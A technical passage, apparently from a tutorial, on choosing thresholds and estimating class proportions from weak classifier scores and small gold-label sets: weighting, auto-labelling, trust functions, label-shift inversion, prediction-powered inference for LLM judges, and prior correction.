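| 10,000 | 1,000 | ±3 | ±4 |

Both margins shrink with the square root of the number of positives, so halving them takes four times as many labels. Estimating recall to within 5 points at every threshold would take 738 positives, or about 7,400 gold labels on randomly sampled examples.

The inequality dates from 1956, and Massart found its best possible constant in 1990. In *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Reeve (2024) proves a version that adapts to the range of thresholds under consideration. If only thresholds with a recall of at least 95% matter, as when someone wants to catch nearly every harmful reply, the margin in large samples is about 44% of the standard one. Around a recall of 30%, it is still 92%.

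### Why a tuned threshold looks better than it is

A sweep picks the threshold that did best on the gold set, and some of that success is luck. If the weak model's scores are pure noise, its true balanced accuracy is 50% at every threshold. But with 20 gold positives and 180 negatives, the best threshold shows a balanced accuracy of about 57% on average. With ten times as many labels, the average falls to about 52%.

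The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the gold set and measure its performance on the other. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. Suppose a 200-label gold set is split into halves with 10 positives each. If 3 of the 10 positives in the half used for measurement score above the threshold, the 95% interval for recall runs from 11% to 60%.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the gold labels. With five folds, one chooses a threshold on four, measures its performance on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been held out once. One then chooses the final threshold by a sweep over all the labels. The cross-validated score describes the tuning procedure rather than that final threshold. If the five intermediate thresholds vary widely, for example from 0.1 to 0.25, the gold set is too small to determine the threshold reliably.

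Neither method makes the choice of threshold more stable, but smoothing can. One fits a smooth curve for the probability of harm at each score, such as a logistic regression with two parameters, and calculates the best threshold from the curve and the 100,000 pool scores. The curve does not follow every jump in the gold labels, but it introduces some bias if the true relationship has a different shape.

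Trying fewer thresholds also reduces the scope for luck, though sometimes not by enough. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, score weak labels by how likely they are to be correct and keep the ones above a threshold. On chess puzzles, they used 3,000 gold labels to look for the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the kept labels are wrong. If $n$ gold examples score above a fixed threshold and a fraction $\hat r$ of their weak labels are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate below

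$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They had 3,000 candidate thresholds, and a guarantee that covers all of them requires $\delta/3000$ in place of $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the lowest bound at any threshold was then about 15%, so none met the target. Their main result omits the correction. It uses a threshold of 0.895, which kept 16% of a held-out pool with a measured error rate below 10%.

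Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest cutting the candidates to about 100 or splitting the gold labels into one part for choosing the threshold and another for checking it. By their own formula, 100 candidates would still be too many here, because the margin would shrink by only 18% and the bound would stay above 12% at every threshold. A sharper inequality would lower the bound more, because Hoeffding's margin is as wide for an error rate of 5% as for one of 50%. A bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the kind that Reeve uses, is tighter when errors are rare. The chosen threshold keeps about 474 of the 3,000 gold puzzles, with an error rate near 5%, and this bound is 9.7% there after correction for 100 candidates.

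### Labelling more of the likely positives

If a gold set has too few positives, one option is to label more examples where positives are common. Suppose that, of the same 200 labels, 100 go to the 10,000 replies that score above 0.226 and 100 to the 90,000 below. The first group yields about 30 harmful replies and the second about 8, which together is nearly twice as many as a random gold set of the same size contains.

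This gold set no longer resembles the pool, so each label needs a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. A gold reply from the high group had a chance of 1 in 100 and stands for 100 replies in the pool. One from the low group stands for 900. Every count in the sweep then becomes a sum of weights. The estimated number of harmful replies, for instance, is 30.3 × 100 + 7.7 × 900, or about 10,000, which is correct. Leaving the weights out gives wrong answers, however large the gold set:

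| Typical result | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful replies | 10% | 19% |
| Recall at 0.226 | 30% | 80% |
| F1 at 0.226 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Threshold with the highest F1 | 0.165 | 0.22 |

The unweighted sweep misses the best threshold and halves the share of replies that get hard labels. It also greatly overstates recall, because it undercounts the harmful replies with low scores. Leaving out the weights does not affect thresholds chosen for accuracy or for known error penalties, since these depend only on how often replies with a given score are harmful, and sampling by score does not change that.

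Oversampling high scores adds positives to the gold set but improves the recall estimate less than those extra positives would imply, because most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the sparse harmful replies below the threshold. With 200 gold labels drawn at random, the standard error of recall at a threshold of 0.226 is about 10 points. The 100/100 split reduces it to 8, but a 160/40 split raises it to 12, because the missed positives then have to be estimated from 40 labels, each with a weight of 2,250.

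Choosing which replies to label by anything other than the score is riskier. If annotators label only replies that users complained about, harmful replies will be over-represented at every score, and even the cost-based thresholds will be wrong. Weighting can't correct this, because replies that drew no complaint had no chance of selection. Every reply in the pool needs a known chance of entering the gold set, even a small one.

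### Threshold-based auto-labelling

So far every example in the pool has received a label. We can instead label only the examples on which the model is reliable enough and leave the rest for humans or a better model. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a procedure of this kind, modelled on commercial services such as Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth. The user sets a maximum error rate for the machine-made labels, and the procedure is designed to label as much of the pool as possible within that limit.

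It needs a random sample of the pool with human labels, the validation set, which plays the role of the gold set. It also needs human labels for training, and works in rounds:

1. Train a model on all the training labels collected so far.
2. Find the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate on the validation set, plus a safety margin based on its standard deviation, is within the limit. Skip thresholds with too few examples above them.
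3. Give every pool example above the threshold the model's label, and remove it from the pool. Remove validation examples above the threshold as well, so that the validation set still resembles what remains.
4. Ask humans to label another batch, chosen from the examples on which the model is least sure, and start again.

The machine-made labels never go into the training data of later rounds. In the experiments, each class has its own threshold, because a model may be reliable when it predicts one class and unreliable when it predicts another. If the weak model is fixed, as in weak-to-strong training, steps 2 and 3 run only once.

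This procedure can work well even with a poor model. In one test, the data formed two concentric circles, one per class, and the models were linear, so every model was wrong on half of the full dataset. The procedure still labelled nearly all the points with under 1% error, because each round removed a region that some line could separate. Training a single model with actively chosen labels and then applying a threshold labelled only about a quarter of the points.

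The drawback is the number of validation labels needed. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that keeping the excess error to around $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ validation labels in each round. They also show that when the number of labels falls below a lower bound of the same order, the true error exceeds the estimate by more than $\epsilon$ at least a quarter of the time. The upper bound worsens rapidly when only a small share of the examples lies above the threshold. On the chatbot pool, a gold set of 200 contains on average 0.4 replies that score above 0.5, which is too few to verify a threshold there.

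The experiments show the same dependence. Coverage here is the share of the pool that the machine labels:

| Data and error limit | Validation labels | Error and coverage without margin | Error and coverage with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), 5% | 200 | 4.8%, 83% | 2.3%, 68% |
| | 1,000 | 4.7%, 93% | 1.6%, 70% |
| Images in 200 classes (Tiny-ImageNet), 10% | 2,000 | no labels | no labels |
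| | 6,000 | 14.2%, 17% | 10.6%, 10% |
| | 10,000 | 13.4%, 44% | 9.0%, 32% |

On the reviews, which have two equal classes, 200 validation labels were enough. On Tiny-ImageNet, the procedure labelled nothing when it had 2,000 validation labels, or about 10 per class. Even with 10,000, its error exceeded the limit unless it used the safety margin, because choosing the lowest threshold that appears to qualify tends to select one whose validation error happens to be lower than its true error. Vishwakarma and colleagues mention active testing, a newer family of methods for choosing which examples to label for evaluation, as a possible way to reduce the number of labels needed.

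A better confidence score can also raise coverage. *Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the model's output probability with a learned confidence function called Colander. A small network takes the outputs of the model's last two layers as input and learns to give high scores to correct predictions and low scores to wrong ones. The method trains this network on one part of the validation set and chooses the class thresholds on the other, which avoids the optimism described above.

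On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the procedure labelled 14% of the pool within a 5% error limit when it used output probabilities. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, raised coverage to 23% but also raised the error to 7.3%. Colander covered 78.5% with an error of 3.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, coverage rose from 33% to 59% with Colander, while the error fell from 11.1% to 1.4%. Calibration helps little because the procedure depends on how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. Colander can improve that separation because it uses information that the output probability discards.

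The gains are large, but they were achieved with many human labels available. For a CIFAR-10 pool of 40,000 images, the experiments allowed 10,000 labels for training and 8,000 for validation, and used 2,000 more to choose the method's settings.

### The undecided zone

With two classes and a separate threshold for each, replies that score above the upper threshold become positive, those below the lower one become negative, and those in between get no label. Using two thresholds can distort the class balance more than using one.

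Apply a 5% error limit to each class on the chatbot pool. For positive labels, precision has to reach 95%, which takes a threshold of 0.944. A pool of 100,000 replies will almost certainly contain none that score so high. For negative labels, the limit allows a threshold of 0.12:

| | Replies | Actually harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful (above 0.944) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Undecided (0.12 to 0.944) | 31,648 | 6,583 | 20.8% |
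| Labelled harmless (below 0.12) | 68,352 | 3,417 | 5.0% |

Machine labels cover 68% of the pool and stay within the error limit, but none of them are positive. A student model trained on them alone would learn to label everything harmless. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.5 would add only 195 positive labels, or 0.3% of the total.

The undecided replies, by contrast, are harmful twice as often as the pool as a whole. Anyone labelling them with a threshold, or estimating their class proportions, needs gold labels from the same zone. They can still use the original gold set after dropping the replies outside the zone, as the auto-labelling procedure does, but a 200-label set then has only about 63 replies left, 13 of them harmful. Even if humans label the entire zone correctly, the finished dataset has 6.6% positives instead of 10%, because the machine has labelled 3,417 harmful replies as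 negative.

The shift is larger still in a pool where a sixth of the replies score 0.6 and the rest score zero. The 5% limit allows correct negative labels for every reply at zero, but no positive labels. The replies left unlabelled are 60% harmful, so the class that is rare in the full pool is the majority among them.

### Trust functions

The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues are learned confidence scores for weak-to-strong training. After the weak model answers a question, a small network takes the model's internal activations at the last token of the answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. The small network learns from a different dataset that has true answers. For general-knowledge questions, it trained on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark,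 and then scored weak labels on five other multiple-choice benchmarks.

The comparison below uses students from two open model families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The weak model is the smallest in the student's family, except in mathematics, where it is Qwen3-1.7B. All selection methods keep the same number of examples, and the last column gives results for the same number of true labels.

| Task and student | Random weak labels | Highest output confidence | Trust function | True labels |
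|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The trust function beat both random selection and selection by output confidence in all five cases, leading the better of the two by 0.6 to 6 points. Selecting by output confidence barely beat random selection in some cases and did worse in others. A large gap to true labels can still remain, as in the OLMo2 chess result.

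The comparison with output confidence somewhat favours the trust function, which learned from thousands of gold labels while the confidence score used none. On chess, a trust function trained on 100 labelled examples ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 76% of the time, rising to 84% with 1,000 examples and 96% with 50,000. The general-knowledge and mathematics experiments also used true answers from the target data to decide how many examples to keep, though not which ones. Without those answers, one would need a calibrated threshold like the one for the chess puzzles.

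Gold labels from another task can replace gold labels from the pool only if the two tasks have the same form. A trust function trained on MMLU ranked answers correctly 92% of the time on the other multiple-choice benchmarks, while one trained on chess did so 56% of the time on the same questions, little better than chance.

Filtering by trust also changes the mix of examples. When the weak model was Qwen3-1.7B, 57% of the mathematics problems that the filter kept came from the easiest level, which makes up 12% of the dataset. This could be damaging when a class is rare. On the chatbot pool, a weak model with a threshold of one half is most reliable about the replies with the lowest scores. If the trust score contains no information beyond the output probability, the most trusted half of the pool is every reply that scores below 0.074. About 97% of those labels are correct, and all of them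 are negative. Activations that carry extra information about harm would move some positive labels up the ranking, but a filter based only on correctness won't necessarily keep the classes in proportion.

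## Estimating the class proportions of the pool

To assign hard labels in the right proportions, we first need to estimate the pool's class proportions. Averaging the weak model's scores works only if the model is calibrated on the pool, and a model trained on balanced data usually isn't. The alternatives are to count positives in a gold set, correct the weak model's count of positives for its error rates, or combine the two.

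### Label shift

Correcting the weak model's count requires an assumption about what its training data and the pool have in common. The usual one is label shift: the classes occur in different proportions, but the examples within each class have the same distribution. With $x$ for an example and $y$ for its class,

$$p_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = p_{\text{pool}}(x \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y) \neq p_{\text{pool}}(y).$$

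*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which makes the disease more common without changing what it looks like on an X-ray. Other names for the same assumption include "target shift" and "prior probability shift" (Chow, 2022, *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*). The field concerned with estimating the new proportions is called quantification.

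Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed while the mix of examples changes. During an outbreak, a patient with a cough becomes more likely to have pneumonia, which label shift allows and covariate shift rules out.

Under label shift, the weak model's true positive rate (TPR, or recall) and false positive rate (FPR) carry over to the pool because they depend only on what harmful and harmless replies look like. Precision and calibration change because they also depend on how common each class is.

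If someone made the balanced training set by randomly dropping harmless replies from the same traffic as the pool, the assumption holds exactly. It is much less plausible if the harmful training examples came from testers trying to provoke the chatbot and the pool comes from ordinary users, because the two sets may then contain different kinds of harmful replies.

### A weak model with only two scores

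In a second example, a weak model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies outputs only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and is calibrated on data like its training set. Its mean score on such data must be 0.5, so half of the replies score 0.8. Of these, 80% are harmful, so the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2.

The model then scores a pool of 100,000 replies, 10% of them harmful, and label shift holds:

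| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 26,000 | 30.8% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 72,000 | 74,000 | 2.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

The model is no longer calibrated. Its mean score is 35.6%, and a threshold of 0.5 labels 26% of the pool positive. Both figures are far above the true 10%. In the Beta(1,9) pool, by contrast, the same threshold labelled far too few replies positive.

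Lipton, Wang and Smola show that such a model can still detect a change in class proportions. If label shift holds and the model is better than chance, the share of positive predictions differs between two datasets exactly when the class proportions differ. A fall in this share from 50% on balanced data to 26% on the pool therefore shows, without any gold labels, that harmful replies are rarer in the pool, but it doesn't test whether label shift holds.

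### Counting gold labels

With a random gold set of $n$ replies, the obvious estimate is the fraction that are harmful. It is unbiased whatever the weak model does, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}},$$

or 0.021 for a prior $\pi$ of 10% and 200 labels. If 20 of the 200 are harmful, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. Getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes 900 labels.

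This is accurate enough for some purposes. On the Beta(1,9) pool, an estimate one standard error too low (7.9%) or too high (12.1%) would move the threshold that matches the prior from 0.226 to 0.25 or 0.21, respectively. Counting works less well for very rare classes. At a prior of 1%, the standard error is 0.7 points, or 70% of the prior.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

In terms of the two error rates, the hardened share $h$ is

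$$h = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

Solving for the prior gives

$$\pi = \frac{h - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In the two-score pool this is (0.26 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1, the true prior. Epidemiologists have used the idea since 1966 and call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting disease counts for screening test errors. Quantification researchers call it "adjusted count", and Lipton, Wang and Smola called their version Black Box Shift Estimation.

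The formula also shows which way the raw count errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the hardened share is too high when the prior is below

$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})}$$

and too low when it is above. For the two-score model the crossing point is 50%. For the Beta(1,9) model with a threshold of one half it is 0.1%, because the model almost never makes a false positive and misses nearly every true one.

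With more than two classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of class $j$ that the model labels as class $i$. Multiplying this matrix by the true class proportions gives the predicted proportions, so multiplying the predicted proportions by the matrix's inverse gives the true ones. Lipton, Wang and Smola prove that the estimate converges to the truth as the data grow, even if the model is biased or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix has an inverse and the training data include every class in the pool.

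*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes this hard version from a soft one, which uses the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted class. In the two-score example, harmful replies have a mean score of 0.68 and harmless ones 0.32, so the soft version gives (0.356 − 0.32)/(0.68 − 0.32), which is again 0.1. The two versions are equivalent here because there are only two scores. The soft version is useful when scores are continuous, since it needs no threshold.

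*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) stresses that the error rates have to come from labelled examples that the weak model did not train on. The method's main advantage is that these examples need not come from the pool. Suppose the developers of the two-score model held back 10,000 balanced examples. Inversion then estimates the pool's prior with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, using no gold labels from the pool. Counting the classes in a gold-labelled sample of the pool would take more than 1,100 labels to be as accurate.

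### When the two error rates are close

The denominator, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, known as Youden's J, is the slope $a-b$ that limited what a student could learn from hard labels. Dividing by $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator. Measuring the two-score model's FPR as 0.22 instead of 0.20 lowers the estimated prior from 10% to 6.9%. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) names this sensitivity to slight errors in the confusion matrix as the method's limitation.

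When the error rates come from $m_1$ positive and $m_0$ negative labelled examples and the pool is large, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}.$$

On the Beta(1,9) pool with 200 random gold labels, the formula gives the estimate an error of 9 percentage points at a threshold of 0.226 and 32 points at 0.5. The true error at 0.5 is worse, because in about two thirds of gold sets no reply scores above 0.5, so both measured rates are zero and the estimate is undefined.

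Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. Vucetic and Obradovic's *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution* gives an example in which a model with the same error rates as our two-score model labels 90% of a pool positive. The model would label only 80% of an all-positive pool positive on average, so inversion gives a prior of 117%.

Vucetic and Obradovic repeatedly resample the labelled data and the pool, invert each time, discard the impossible results and average the rest. The spread of the results also gives an interval. Across 16 simulated settings, their 90% intervals contained the true proportions 83% to 92% of the time. Discarding negative results biases the average upwards when the true prior is close to zero, so the method works less well for rare classes. When a class is so rare that the labelled sample may contain no examples of it, they add one imaginary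 example of each class to the counts.

Regularisation reduces the instability by pulling the estimate towards a default. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses weights $w$, the ratio of each class's share in the pool to its share in the labelled data. In the two-score example, the weights are 0.2 for harmful replies and 1.8 for harmless ones. Multiplying them by the labelled proportions, as *RLSbench* (2023) does, gives the pool proportions of 10% and 90%.

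If nothing has shifted, every weight is 1, so they estimate the departure $\theta = w - 1$ and penalise its size:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \lVert \hat C\theta - \hat b\rVert + \Delta\lVert\theta\rVert, \qquad \hat w = 1 + \lambda\hat\theta.$$

Here $\hat C$ holds the share of labelled examples with each pair of predicted and true classes, and $\hat b$ is the change in predicted proportions between the labelled data and the pool. The penalty $\Delta$ should reflect how wrong $\hat C$ might be, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to trust the result.

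For the two-score model, a penalty below 0.3 leaves the estimated prior at 10%, and a penalty above 0.3 moves it to 50%, the proportion in the labelled data. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ with a small penalty gives an estimate of 30%. Assuming no shift is a poor default when the weak model was trained on balanced data and the positive class is known to be rare.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested the method by retraining image classifiers with the estimated weights. It beat plain inversion in all their settings on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, especially when the shift was large and there was little data. On MNIST with 1,000 labelled examples, ignoring the weights worked best when there were very few unlabelled examples from the new distribution, a partial correction worked best with 10 to 500, and the full correction worked best with more than 1,000. The researchers warn that classifiers trained without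 any weights sometimes beat both methods.

### Combining gold labels with the weak model's predictions

If the gold set is a random sample of the pool, inversion makes poor use of it. Suppose that 22 of 200 gold replies (11%) are harmful. The weak model gives 60 of the 200 (30%) a score of 0.8, including 18 of the harmful ones. Only 26% of the pool scores 0.8, so the gold set probably contains slightly too many harmful replies.

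Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses that discrepancy to adjust the gold count. Write $\hat\pi_g$ for the gold count, $h_g$ for the hardened share of the gold set and $h$ for that of the pool. The general form is

$$\hat\pi = \hat\pi_g + \lambda\,(h - h_g).$$

This $\lambda$ is different from the one in the regularised estimator. The original PPI sets it to 1, which corrects the hardened share of the pool by the average error on the gold set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also analyses a tuned version, PPI++, which chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the estimate's variance. With a large pool, the best value is the share of harmful replies among those labelled positive minus the share among those labelled negative.

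Inversion with error rates from the same gold set has this form too, with $\lambda = 1/J$. This follows from substituting the gold set's own hardened share, $h_g = \text{FPR} + \hat\pi_g J$, into the inversion formula. The estimators therefore differ only in how strongly they react to the discrepancy of four points:

| Estimator | $\lambda$ in this gold set | Estimated prior | Standard error over many gold sets |
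|---|---|---|---|
| Gold count | 0 | 11.0% | 2.1 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.27 | 9.9% | 1.9 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 7.0% | 3.0 |
| Inversion | 1.72 | 4.1% | 4.7 |

Plain PPI and inversion correct too much for a surplus of high scores in the gold set. Such a surplus mostly reflects harmless replies that happened to score high, so it justifies only a small correction. The tuned estimate can easily be calculated by hand. In the gold set, 30% of the replies that score 0.8 are harmful, as are 2.9% of those that score 0.2. In the pool, 26% of replies score 0.8 and 74% score 0.2, so the estimate is 0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 2.9% = 9.9%.

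Chen and colleagues prove that, when the gold set is a random sample of the same data, plain PPI has lower variance than inversion unless the predictions are perfect. For large samples and hard labels, tuned PPI has the lowest attainable variance, as does fitting the prior and both error rates together by maximum likelihood.

Even the best combination gains little from a poor weak model. The table below gives standard errors in percentage points for a 10% prior and 200 random gold labels. The gold count's standard error is 2.1 points throughout.

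| TPR | FPR | $J$ | Inversion | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

With the two-score model, tuned PPI makes 200 gold labels about as informative as 240 would be without it. On the Beta(1,9) pool, it makes them about as informative as 220, and only if it uses the full scores instead of hard labels. Chen and colleagues recommend a flexible regression of the true label on the score, because the best correction may not be linear.

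Lee and colleagues derive when inversion beats a plain gold count for the same number of labels. If the model is equally accurate on both classes, it must be at least 85% accurate when the classes are equally common, and about 93% accurate when positives make up 10% of the pool. At 80% accuracy, as in the two-score example, inversion does worse than the gold count at every prior.

The ranking reverses if the labelled examples come from data with different class proportions. Suppose that someone applies each estimator to the two-score pool using a very large balanced dataset as the gold set:

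| Estimator | What has to be the same in both datasets | Estimated prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gold count | The class prior | 50% |
| Tuned PPI | The share of harmful replies at each score | 35.6% |
| Plain PPI | The gap between the prior and the hardened share | 26% |
| Inversion | TPR and FPR | 10% |

Only inversion gives the right answer, because the error rates are the only quantities in the table that label shift leaves unchanged. In simulations, Lee and colleagues held the true proportion at 50% and varied the proportion in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Again, only inversion stayed unbiased.

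### Corrections for language-model judges

Most recent work on these estimators concerns language models that grade other models' answers. Here the grading model is the weak model, and the class prior is the share of answers that are correct or that humans prefer.

Lee and colleagues applied inversion to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and took a random 10% of the human votes as gold labels. For all six models they examined, the corrected win rate was on average closer to the human win rate than the uncorrected rate from the judge's votes. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

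Inversion was still not the best use of those votes. Lee and colleagues measured the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for inversion to beat simply counting the human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on newer Arena data, in which people chose between Claude Opus 4 and one of three rivals. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. With 10% of the votes as gold labels, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

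| Estimator | Width of the 90% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27 to 30 |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Inversion | 76 to 96 |

The raw count did worst in some cases, with intervals that never contained the true win rate. The comparison did not include a plain count of the gold labels. With 41 to 49 labels per pair of models, the usual formula gives that count a 90% interval about 25 points wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing beyond what the human votes already provided.

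*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's TPR and FPR into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. One version lets the two rates vary between groups of outputs.

That variation can be large. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. $J$ ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and the interval for the latter included zero. In the worst case, inversion with one shared set of error rates ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ with its interval before relying on any corrected estimate, and measuring it separately for each model whose answers the judge grades.

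In the chatbot pool, error rates measured on one chatbot's replies may therefore not apply to another's. A small gold set can reveal this. In the two-score example, the standard error is 0.9 points for inversion with 10,000 held-out examples and 2.1 points for a count of 200 gold labels. If both methods are working, their estimates should differ by more than about 4.6 points only one time in twenty. A larger gap suggests that the error rates have changed, in which case the gold count is more reliable.

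## Correcting probabilities for a new class prior, and estimating it by EM

A weak model trained on balanced data gives scores that are too high for a pool with few positives. In the two-score example, only 30.8% of the pool replies that score 0.8 are harmful. If the pool's prior is known or well estimated, a short formula can correct every score. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows that applying the formula repeatedly also gives an estimate of the prior, without any gold labels.

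### The correction formula

Write $s$ for the raw score, $\pi_0$ for the share of positives in the weak model's training data and $\pi$ for their share in the pool. Bayes' rule splits the odds of harm into two factors:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}\cdot\frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

The right-hand factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the reply is of harmful replies than of harmless ones. Label shift leaves it unchanged. Correcting a score therefore means taking out the old prior odds and putting in the new ones:

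$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

Moving from a prior of 50% to one of 10% divides all odds by nine. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 4/9, or a probability of 0.308. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.027. Both results match the shares of harmful replies found earlier by counting.

The old prior, $\pi_0$, should be the class proportions of the data the model was most recently trained on. In *Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors*, Sulc and Matas (2018) took an image classifier trained on unbalanced classes and continued training it on balanced ones. After only a few training steps, correcting from the balanced proportions worked better than correcting from the original ones. For a weak model that was pretrained and then finetuned, $\pi_0$ is therefore the prior of the finetuning data.

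### Correction as a choice of threshold

With two classes, a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score, so correction never changes the order of the examples. Cutting the corrected scores at $t$ gives the same labels as cutting the raw scores where

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

For a change from 50% to 10%, a threshold of 0.5 on corrected scores equals a threshold of 0.9 on raw ones. Suppose that the weak model for the Beta(1,9) pool had been trained on balanced data and ranked the replies just as well. Each of the earlier thresholds then has an equivalent on its raw scores:

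| Criterion | Threshold on corrected scores | Threshold on raw scores | Hardened share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.2% |
| Missed positive costs three times as much | 0.250 | 0.750 | 7.5% |
| Match the class prior | 0.226 | 0.724 | 10.0% |
| F1 | 0.165 | 0.640 | 19.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.100 | 0.500 | 38.7% |

With the threshold kept at one half, correcting the scores raises label accuracy from 66% (bottom row) to 90% (top row) but lowers recall from 74% to 1%.

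If the gold set is large enough to tune the threshold directly, correction doesn't change the hard labels, because tuning gives the same labels with corrected or raw scores. Correction helps when the gold set is too small for tuning, since a rough estimate of the prior is enough to convert the cost formula's threshold into one for the raw scores. Correction also matters when the student is trained on soft labels, because uncorrected labels would overstate the average rate of harm.

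Correcting for a new class prior can raise accuracy by several percentage points when the new proportions are known. Sulc and Matas trained image classifiers on unbalanced data and tested them on equal numbers of each class. The correction raised accuracy by 4.0 points on 8,142 species of plants, animals and fungi, by 3.9 points on nearly 1,400 species of fungi, and by 1.3 points on a set of web images.

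### Several classes

With more than two classes, each probability is multiplied by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1:

$$s'_k = \frac{s_k\,\pi_k/\pi_{0,k}}{\sum_j s_j\,\pi_j/\pi_{0,j}}.$$

Choosing the class with the largest corrected probability is the same as using the weighted rule from the discussion of thresholds, with weights $\pi_k/\pi_{0,k}$. The formula gives all the relative weights from an estimate of the class proportions, without a grid search. If mistakes on some classes are more serious than on others, one multiplies each class's weight by the seriousness of a mistake on that class.

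Suppose a model trained on three equally common classes assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to an example, and the classes make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the pool. Dividing each class's share of the pool by its one-third share of the training data gives weights of 2.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The corrected probability of the most common class is then 0.70, so the example moves to that class from the rarest one.

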